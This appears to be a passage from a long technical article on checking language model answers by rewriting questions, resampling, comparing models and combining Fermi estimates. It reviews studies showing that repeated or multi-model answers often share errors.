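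From these rates, we can calculate how well the comparison would have caught errors in the standard answers. The five systems got 192 of those answers wrong, and the comparison would have flagged 178 of them (93%) because the versions disagreed or at least one had no readable answer. But 1,002 of its 1,180 flags (85%) would have been on right answers, because the rewritten version introduced a mistake that the original didn't have.

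### Why so few errors were shared

The low rate of shared errors depends on the kind of problem. The questions supplied every figure, so the models did not have to recall any, and the templates left little doubt about the meaning or the formula. Most of the remaining mistakes were slips in handling the numbers, and such slips depend on how the question presents those numbers. For example, a model that forgets to convert centimetres to metres cannot make that mistake when the question gives the length in metres.

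Changing the units is much less likely to expose an error in a recalled figure. Suppose a model incorrectly gives a lake's area from memory as 500 square kilometres. When asked for the area in square miles, it may convert the same figure and answer 193. The two answers agree after conversion, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

A misreading can also persist when the notation changes. In the earlier problem about a hunter, two routes multiplied the wrong day's cougars by three. Writing "fifteen" instead of 15 would not correct that error.

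### When the parser creates the disagreement

Comparing thousands of replies requires a *parser*, a program that extracts the final number from each one. Atta-Duncan's parser accepted 14940 and 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴. The prompt asked for a number and a unit without listing the accepted formats. On problems with scientific notation, the models often gave answers in the same notation, which the parser rejected. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on these problems, and the best system scored only 34.7%.

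A second pass used fixed rules to remove bold type, ignore capitalisation in the label before the answer, and convert numbers such as 1.494 × 10⁴ into the accepted form. This recovered 4,017 right answers from 5,000 replies and raised the scores to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Without it, the systems would have appeared to get every version right on only 57.4% to 78.5% of all problems.

A limit on reply length also lowered the scores. The two versions of Qwen3.5 9B reached the limit on 85 and 110 of the 1,000 problems with scientific notation. They answered 98.6% and 99.6% of the rest correctly.

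An automatic cross-check therefore has to convert units, notation and formatting to a common form before comparing answers, and it should count an unfinished reply as missing rather than as a disagreement. Reading a sample of the flagged pairs would soon reveal a fault like the one with scientific notation. Better parsing cannot help with an answer such as 3,630 metres, which is easy to parse but wrong.

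### Rewriting the numbers or rewording the sentence

Atta-Duncan also tested whether rewriting the numbers is a better check than rewording the text around them. The test used 120 of the problems and 9,000 calls to the five systems. Each method made three calls per problem. The paraphrasing method used the standard question and two rewordings with the same numbers and units. The number-rewriting method used the standard question, a version with fractions, and a version with other units or percentages. A third method repeated the standard question.

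The final answer was the one that at least two of the three replies gave, and any disagreement raised a flag. Across 1,200 sets of replies for each method, paraphrasing raised 15 flags, all false alarms. Rewriting the numbers raised 122, and the final answer was wrong in only one of those cases. Under both methods, the replies were always right when all three matched.

These problems were too easy to show which method catches more errors, because there were almost no wrong final answers. This is partly due to the vote. If a model makes a unit error in one version, the other two outvote it, so the flag falls on an answer that is already right. The test does show that rewriting numbers in forms a model handles badly can produce many false alarms with almost no benefit.

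The direction of the rewrite matters too. Mistral Small 4's results on the 1,000 unit problems break down as follows.

| Standard units | Smaller units | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 692 |
| Right | Wrong | 288 |
| Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 |

Suppose a user asks a question in centimetres and checks the answer by asking it again in metres. Comparing the two answers flags at least 288 of the 301 wrong answers and only 7 right ones. If the user starts in metres and checks in centimetres, the comparison flags 288 right answers and at most 20 wrong ones. A rewrite is more useful when it makes the question easier, for example by putting every quantity in the unit that the answer requires.

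### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

Research on how models compare quantities helps explain why some rewrites would work better than others. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two quantities was larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the answer depends on the sign of this sum:

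log₁₀(110 ÷ 1.2) + log₁₀(0.01 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first term compares the numerals, and the second compares the units, since a centimetre is 0.01 metres. The sum is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the sum was far from zero but made many more mistakes when it was close to zero, where the difference in numerals and the difference in units nearly cancel.

One way to compare quantities in different units is to convert both to the same unit. To test whether models did something equivalent to this, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the true difference in size explained 69% of the variation in preference over all pairs, but only 2% for pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together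 explained 82% over all pairs and 76% for the close pairs.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activity. Changes tied to the numeral and unit cues shifted the answers more effectively than changes tied to the alternatives. Both results suggest that the models used separate cues from the number and the unit instead of relying only on a conversion. Most were base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, and the prompts required an immediate answer. A model that writes out the conversion may do much better.

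If this account is right, changing 110 cm to 1,100 mm would be a poor check, because the larger numeral still goes with the smaller unit and the model could easily repeat its mistake. Changing 1.2 m to 120 cm removes the conflict, because both lengths are then in centimetres and the model only has to compare the numerals.

### Checks on probabilities

Probabilities suit this kind of testing because they must obey exact rules, which can be checked even when the outcome of a forecast may not be known for years. Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants and put them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, taking the median of several replies. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, which for the first two rules means a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

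| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years only rise, or only fall, where the quantity must | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between replies doesn't account for most of this. Repeating the paraphrasing test with identical questions produced less than a fifth as many strong violations.

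They also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write out the opposite question and answer both together. With this prompt, GPT-4's strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the paraphrasing rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So passing one check after such a prompt is weak evidence that a model would pass another.

A fixed cut-off in percentage points treats all gaps of the same size alike. Paleka and colleagues instead measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and gives the same event a 40% chance when the question is worded differently. The trader moves both forecasts to one probability, *p*, in a market that rewards traders by the change in the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The combined profit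 is:

- ln(*p* ÷ 0.7) + ln(*p* ÷ 0.4) if the event happens
- ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.3) + ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.6) if it doesn't

At *p* = 0.555, both expressions equal about 0.095, so the trader makes the same profit either way. The earlier threshold of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite corresponds to a profit of about 0.01.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057. The extra strictness makes sense for forecasts, since going from 1% to 11% turns a remote possibility into a serious one.

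Averaged over ten rules, the profit measure correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. Rules about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where systems that broke the rule more badly tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50% to every question passes this check and the paraphrasing check perfectly.

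### Repeated tries and close variants in frontier models

Most of these results come from small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 leading systems of late 2026 answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four. The variants in a group change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, without web search or code.

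The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and they solved every group at least once when allowed four tries. But on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

Astra's accuracy on single answers was 97.8%. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors cluster in a few groups. A second try or a close variant is therefore more likely to fail on a question the model has already got wrong. Comparing the answers could still reveal the error if the wrong answers differ, but the scores don't show how often they do.

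These scores also depend on an answer key. Changing the objects in a question can change the right answer, as when a second picture contains a different number of coffee mugs. A user without the key could then compare repeated attempts at one question, but not answers to different variants.

The questions are harder for models than easy questions usually are, because Kelly and colleagues kept the starting question for a group only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Pictures accompany 79 of the 136 groups, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Only 12 of the 544 questions test basic arithmetic, too few to show how often these models would contradict themselves on word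 problems like Atta-Duncan's.

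## Asking the same model again, and asking other models

The easiest cross-check is to send the same question to the same model several more times, or to several models, and compare the answers. The same model's answers can differ because models generate text partly at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much. An arithmetic slip may appear in only some of the replies, but a wrong figure recalled from memory will often appear in all of them.

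### From a majority vote to a confidence score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models solve each problem step by step 40 times and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, but that of the much smaller UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid solutions that lead to the right answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to produce matching answers.

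They also tried giving more weight to solutions to which PaLM assigned a higher probability. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. How often an answer recurred was therefore more informative than the probabilities PaLM assigned.

Researchers soon began using the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, as Kabra and colleagues did when they compared programs with written solutions. *Self-consistency* in this sense is the share of repeated samples from one model that give its most common answer.

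Computing the share requires a rule for when two replies count as the same. Wang and colleagues' program took the first number after the words "The answer is" and looked for exact matches, which works well for school problems with a single exact answer but poorly for estimates and remembered figures. Suppose nine of ten replies about a lake's area are in square kilometres (500 four times, then 495, 502, 510, 520 and 5,000) and the tenth is "193 square miles". Exact matching gives a self-consistency of 40%. Allowing a 5% tolerance around 500 raises it to 80%, and also converting the square miles raises it to 90%.

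Replies compared using a tolerance may not fall into clear groups. At 5%, 96 matches 100 and 100 matches 104, but 96 doesn't match 104. Rounding first doesn't solve this, since 1,249 and 1,251 become 1,200 and 1,300 when rounded to two significant figures. A simple alternative is to count how many other replies are within the tolerance of the median reply.

### Better than the alternatives, on easier questions

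*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of turning repeated answers into a confidence score. Suppose six of ten replies give 42, three give 40 and one gives 12. The first score is self-consistency, the share of replies that give the most common answer, which is 0.6. The second is that answer's lead over the runner-up, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The third is 0.18 and is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the replies are spread over the different answers. The last two scores are lower because they take the rival answers into account.

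The researchers drew 40 samples per question from eight models on nine collections of problems, four of them school arithmetic. They graded each method by its *Brier score*, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a method that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Self-consistency scored 0.119 for GPT-4 (lower is better), while the best alternative, asking the model to describe its confidence in words, scored 0.154. For GPT-3.5 the scores were 0.221 and 0.271, so the model's stated confidence was less useful than always saying 50%. Measuring confidence by the most common answer's lead over the runner-up did slightly better than self-consistency for both models. Lyu and colleagues found noticeable improvements with as few as three to five samples. They also found that Mistral 7B scored worse after further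 training to follow instructions (0.216) than before it (0.183).

### Ding's audit of 265,000 answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested self-consistency on harder questions. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course sampled three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times for each case they ran, for a total of 265,000 samples. Half of the data came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

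Higher self-consistency was weakly to moderately correlated with more right answers in every condition. The rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 on the competition problems. It was higher on the competition problems, which have whole-number answers, in all six conditions (four combinations of model and prompt, one of them run three times), though for GPT-4.1 the difference (0.20 against 0.31) is within the margin of error. Wrong whole-number answers can vary more, which would explain the pattern. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

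The table shows how self-consistency would work as a warning on the science questions if any self-consistency below 80% raised a flag. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's rates.

| Model | Majority answer right | Agreement of at least 80% | Wrong among those | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
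| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall. Checking for that level of agreement would have missed about seven in ten of its wrong answers.

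Part of this agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. A model can look confident on a multiple-choice test because it favours a particular letter, but letter preference can't have this effect when the model has to write a number.

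Ding's results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, because self-consistency can be the best available measure of confidence and still be poor. Lyu and colleagues showed that it beats other measures. Ding found the same order for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions, with correlations of 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true, although the differences could be due to chance. But GPT-4.1's Brier score on the science questions was 0.42, and even the best of the six conditions scored 0.26, slightly worse than always giving 50% confidence.

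The audit has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong or ambiguous reference answers, which would make a consistent model look worse than it is. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), and the two were equally accurate.

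The main audit covers one family of models from 2025, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. In a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the science questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its self-consistency correlated with correctness at 0.74.

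Agreement was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed needed 20 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in wrong majority answers.

### Another model instead of another sample

Different models share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model in a group, and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and wrong answers always match, these correlations imply that a second sample would catch about 18% of the first answer's errors, and a second model about 52%. Combining three different models was also more accurate than combining three samples from the best one, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems the gain was smaller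 and could have been due to chance.

A second model still often makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same answer to the questions they both got wrong. This is the share *m* in the earlier formula for missed errors.

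| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts the same wrong answer about 74% of the time for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a basic architecture added another 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

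Ding found signs of the same thing between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models. Of the 14 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter.

When models agree on a "wrong" answer, the test is sometimes at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, and found that every pair matched on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was right. But these were extreme cases, and for most questions the reference answer is the only right one.

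### When every model is wrong

Chen also measured how often every model in a group gets the same problem wrong. The group had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open answers, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers could not have exceeded 94.8%. The best single model got 83.6% right.

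The correlations between pairs of models don't reveal this limit. A statistical model that Chen fitted to them predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems. The gap arises if some questions defeat every model. Suppose a share *h* of questions does so, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability *a*. Then

P(all *n* models wrong) = *h* + (1 − *h*) · *a*ⁿ

With *h* = 3% and *a* = 10%, one model is wrong on 12.7% of questions, two are both wrong on 4.0%, three are all wrong on 3.1%, and ten are all wrong on 3.0%. Adding more models after the second or third hardly lowers that rate.

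Chen didn't measure whether the wrong answers matched. The 67 models may have given many different wrong answers on open problems, in which case comparing them would still have revealed an error.

Compared with open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions make it less likely that every model is wrong, but more likely that wrong answers match. With four options, a large group will usually include a model that picks the right one, if only by luck. But two models that are both wrong have only three options to choose from, so they often match by accident. Chen tested the first effect on 79 GPQA questions. At least one model answered each question correctly when it was multiple choice. Without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of the questions (12.7%), as graded by a panel of five language models.

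No study here repeats that test for matching wrong answers, but multiple-choice figures such as the 60% on HELM probably overstate how often wrong numbers match. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, the majority answers from Lu and colleagues' written solutions and programs matched in only 23% of the cases where both were wrong.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

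effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges join the panel, the total can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

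People also disagree on these questions of interpretation, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also found about two effective votes in a test of choosing the better of two replies. None of the tasks involved numbers.

### Choosing which models to ask

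Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. The three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different developers, and a panel of the best judge from each developer was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families, judging claims from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used a second way of reading the internal activity.

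Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models by how differently they write. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together, because replies with a similar structure compress better. They then formed groups of five models and took majority votes on ten other tests. Compared with groups of similar ability, the most diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers (11.4 per 100 questions rather than 12.7) and slightly more right ones.

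The gain is small, and it may be even smaller for numerical questions. Across the ten tests, the correlation between this kind of diversity and matching wrong answers averaged −0.22. It was −0.15 on AIME and −0.03 on GSM8K, where the models made few mistakes to compare.

When choosing models for a majority vote, their accuracy matters at least as much as their diversity. Chen tested every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was less accurate than its best member, by 2 percentage points on a mix of easier tests and by 10 on a harder one, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

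## Estimates that miss by powers of ten

Some quantities appear in no source a model was trained on or can search, so the model has to estimate their parts and combine them. Questions about them are called *Fermi questions*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the classic example, the number of piano tuners in Chicago. To use invented figures, if Chicago has about 3 million people and one piano for every 50 of them, it has 60,000 pianos. If each piano needs tuning once a year and a tuner can do 1,000 a year, the city needs 60 tuners.

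Theoretical physicists generally wanted such estimates to be right within a factor of ten. This is hard because errors in the parts multiply. If someone estimates the number of piano tuners using three times the true number of pianos and a third of the true number of tunings per tuner, the result is nine times too high.

### The realFP questions

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* introduced realFP, a set of 928 Fermi questions from websites, quizzes and science olympiads. Each question has a reference answer, a list of supporting facts and a short program that computes the answer from those facts. To estimate how many jelly beans fill a bucket, for example, the program divides the bucket's volume (0.67 cubic feet) by a bean's volume (0.00012 cubic feet) and gets 5,583.

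The researchers trained T5, an early language model, on such problems. T5 also divided the bucket's volume by the bean's, but it guessed 0.005 cubic feet for the bucket and 0.0005 for the bean, which gave 10 beans. The bucket guess was too low by 2.13 powers of ten and the bean guess was too high by 0.62, so the answer was too low by 2.75 powers of ten, or a factor of about 560.

Faulty reasoning can also produce an estimate close to the right answer. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090.

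The scoring rule described earlier deducts a third of a point for each power of ten by which an answer misses. Answering 1,000 to every question scores 0.22, and T5's direct answers scored at most 0.21. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.40 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. A score of 0.50 means an average miss of at least 1.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 30.

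### Three parts of an error

If the misses were random, a user could cancel them out by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of the realFP questions with their thinking modes off. They put answers from the same model into groups of 2 to 30 and took each group's geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, so 100 and 10,000 average to 1,000.

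They split the order-of-magnitude error of each answer into three parts:

*e* = *μ* + *c* + *u*

- *μ* is the model's overall bias, its average error over all questions.
- *c* is the extra error that the model makes on this particular question, averaged over all its answers to it.
- *u* is what remains, the random deviation of one answer from the model's average on that question.

Suppose the true value is 1,000 and a model answers 10,000, then about 32,000, then 100,000. In powers of ten, the errors are +1, +1.5 and +2. If the model's average error on this question is +1.5 and its overall bias is +0.4, then *c* is +1.1 and the three values of *u* are −0.5, 0 and +0.5.

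Averaging *N* answers to one question gives

average error = *μ* + *c* + (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *N*

The random parts tend to cancel, but *μ* and *c* are the same in every answer, so they remain in the combined estimate. In the example, the geometric mean is about 32,000, which is still 32 times too high. The median does no better. If adding the same amount to every input shifts a rule's result by that amount, the rule keeps any error that all the inputs share.

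Over many questions, let *A* be the variance of *c* and *B* the average variance of *u*. The mean squared error of a team is then *μ*² + *A* + *B* ÷ *N*, which never falls below *μ*² + *A*. The share of the variance that repeated answers have in common is

*ρ* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Its median over the 15 models was 0.906. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges converts this into an effective number of answers:

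30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 ÷ 27.3 ≈ 1.1

Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.906).

The answers to each question scattered independently around a wrong value. The random parts of any two answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to +0.03), so the shared error doesn't mean that the answers influenced one another.

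### What the models got wrong

Only 12% to 34% of the models' answers were right to the order of magnitude, meaning within a factor of about three. Between 30% and 63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

Combining thirty answers reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Combining thirty answers also helped little on 500 questions from Science Olympiad contests, reducing the error by a median of 1.0%.

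Better instructions helped more than repetition. Six models ran with two versions of the prompt, and the second version told them to build a short chain of factors and keep track of units and powers of ten. Their average error fell from 2.53 to 2.34 powers of ten, or about 8%. (These averages count any error above five powers of ten as five.)

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around 2 million. The line Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted for Qwen3 14B implies an answer about 32 times too high when the true value is 100, and about 23 times too low when it is 10 billion. This tendency accounted for a median of only 17% of the variance in error between questions.

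When the researchers fitted a correction on questions with known answers, the best one pulled the estimates closer together, because an extreme estimate is often extreme by mistake. Stretching the estimates away from the middle therefore wouldn't correct the errors. The fitted correction removed a model's overall bias, but it left the errors specific to individual questions as large as before.

Asking different models helped somewhat more than asking one model repeatedly. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers. A team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models, but was not detectably better than the best of the five alone. None of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers scored was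 significantly better than a team made up only of GPT-OSS-20B, the most accurate model.

### Agreement after debate

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the members of a team read one another's answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five, this cut the typical spread between the answers by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 powers of ten. The standard deviation of the question-level error stayed at 2.64 powers of ten. The average error was 2.28 powers of ten for a single answer, 2.25 for five combined answers, and 2.23 for five answers after debate.

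In a separate test, models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that saw other answers, and the spread between their answers grew instead of shrinking. The small gain in accuracy therefore came from the extra attempts, while seeing other answers made the models agree. This makes agreement after a discussion poor evidence that an estimate is right.

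The debate software misread some numbers in scientific notation, so in 22.5% of the single-model teams a member saw a different figure from the one its teammate had written. The results for single-model teams barely changed when the researchers left out the affected teams.

### Changing how the model estimates

Since repeated answers share their largest error, the obvious remedy is a route that works differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several on a pool of five models. In the most promising test, each team member used one of five templates:

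- multiply a chain of factors
- start from a similar quantity of known size and adjust it by a ratio
- set a lower and an upper bound and take their geometric mean
- work backwards from the units of the answer
- label each quantity as known or bounded, and rearrange the estimate to avoid any that is neither

In another test, the model listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them. The table gives the change in average error in powers of ten, where a negative number is an improvement.

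| Change | Compared with | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Five templates | Ordinary prompt | −0.10 |
| Calculator multiplies the factors | Ordinary prompt | +0.54 |
| Calculator, plus a list of reference values | Calculator alone | +0.28 |
| Calculator, plus a different system of units for each member | Calculator alone | +0.12 (may be chance) |

The templates reduced the error by 4.6%. Taken alone, that result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.022), but the researchers tested six changes to the prompt. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.089, so the gain isn't established. The templates are still worth testing further, because the question-level variance also fell by about 10%, which neither averaging nor debate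 achieved.

Using the calculator raised the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that correct multiplication doesn't help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several bad factors can be further off than a single bad guess. Suppose each of four factors is typically off by half a power of ten, or a factor of about three. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by 0.5 × √4, or one power of ten. If the errors are all in the same direction, it is off by two. Estimating from parts is better only if a direct guess would be further off than the product.

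T5's results fit this explanation. When the researchers gave it the relevant facts, its programs scored up to 0.36 and its direct answers 0.18. When it had to produce the facts itself, its programs scored at most 0.04 and its direct answers 0.21.

However, the calculator test changed the answer format as well as who did the multiplication. The ordinary prompts required the final number on the first line and the reasoning after it. With thinking switched off, a model that followed this format had to guess the whole quantity before writing down any factor. In the calculator version, it had to list numbers without units or words, then explain them. Neither format let a model explain each factor first and then multiply, as a person would, so the result is weak evidence against careful written derivations. The same problem may have affected the templates, since they also required the answer before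 the working.

### When the median of thirty guesses helped

*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) found much larger gains from combining guesses. The researchers asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup, and filled the containers to find the true counts. Each model reasoned step by step 30 times, and they took the median answer. The table compares this median with a single answer at temperature zero, which minimises randomness. An error of 1 means that the answer missed by as much as the true value, for example because it was twice as high.

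| Model | Single answer | Median of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.8 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from removing extreme answers. Asked how many marbles fit in a one-cup measure, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different numbers between 0 and 73,384. Their median was 81, and the true count was 62. Self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, couldn't choose among them because none repeated. On a question about Tesla's revenue, Mistral 7B's most common answer was 0, which it gave when it treated the question as unanswerable.

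GPT-4 gained almost nothing. It also gained nothing over a single answer on two other sets of questions, where the models had to predict figures such as car sales from the previous year's number or a candidate's vote share from past elections.

Fortuna and Bertalanič reconcile the two studies by splitting the error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varies between answers. Averaging helps when the varying part is large compared with the shared part. When they ran their own models on the same container questions, the median gain from averaging thirty answers was again small, at 2.1%, but GPT-OSS-20B's error fell by 21.7%. The shared part made up only 19% of its error variance on these questions, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, compared with about 1.2 on realFP.

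Differences in method probably contributed too. Chuang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.4, which makes answers vary more, and their models reasoned before answering. They also measured error relative to the true value, which gives a few huge overestimates heavy weight. An answer of 73,384 marbles counts as an error of about 1,180 on that measure but only 3.1 in powers of ten. Mistral 7B's median was still off by an average of 26.6 times the true value, so a large shared error remained even after taking the median reduced the effect of extreme answers.

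### Second guesses in people

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Vul and Pashler asked volunteers questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists the average squared errors from that experiment as 555 for the first guess, 638 for the second and 508 for the average of the two. Averaging reduced the error by 18% relative to the first guess when the guesses were three weeks apart, compared with 8% without the delay. Steegen and colleagues confirmed in their own preregistered experiment that averaging helps both with and without the delay.

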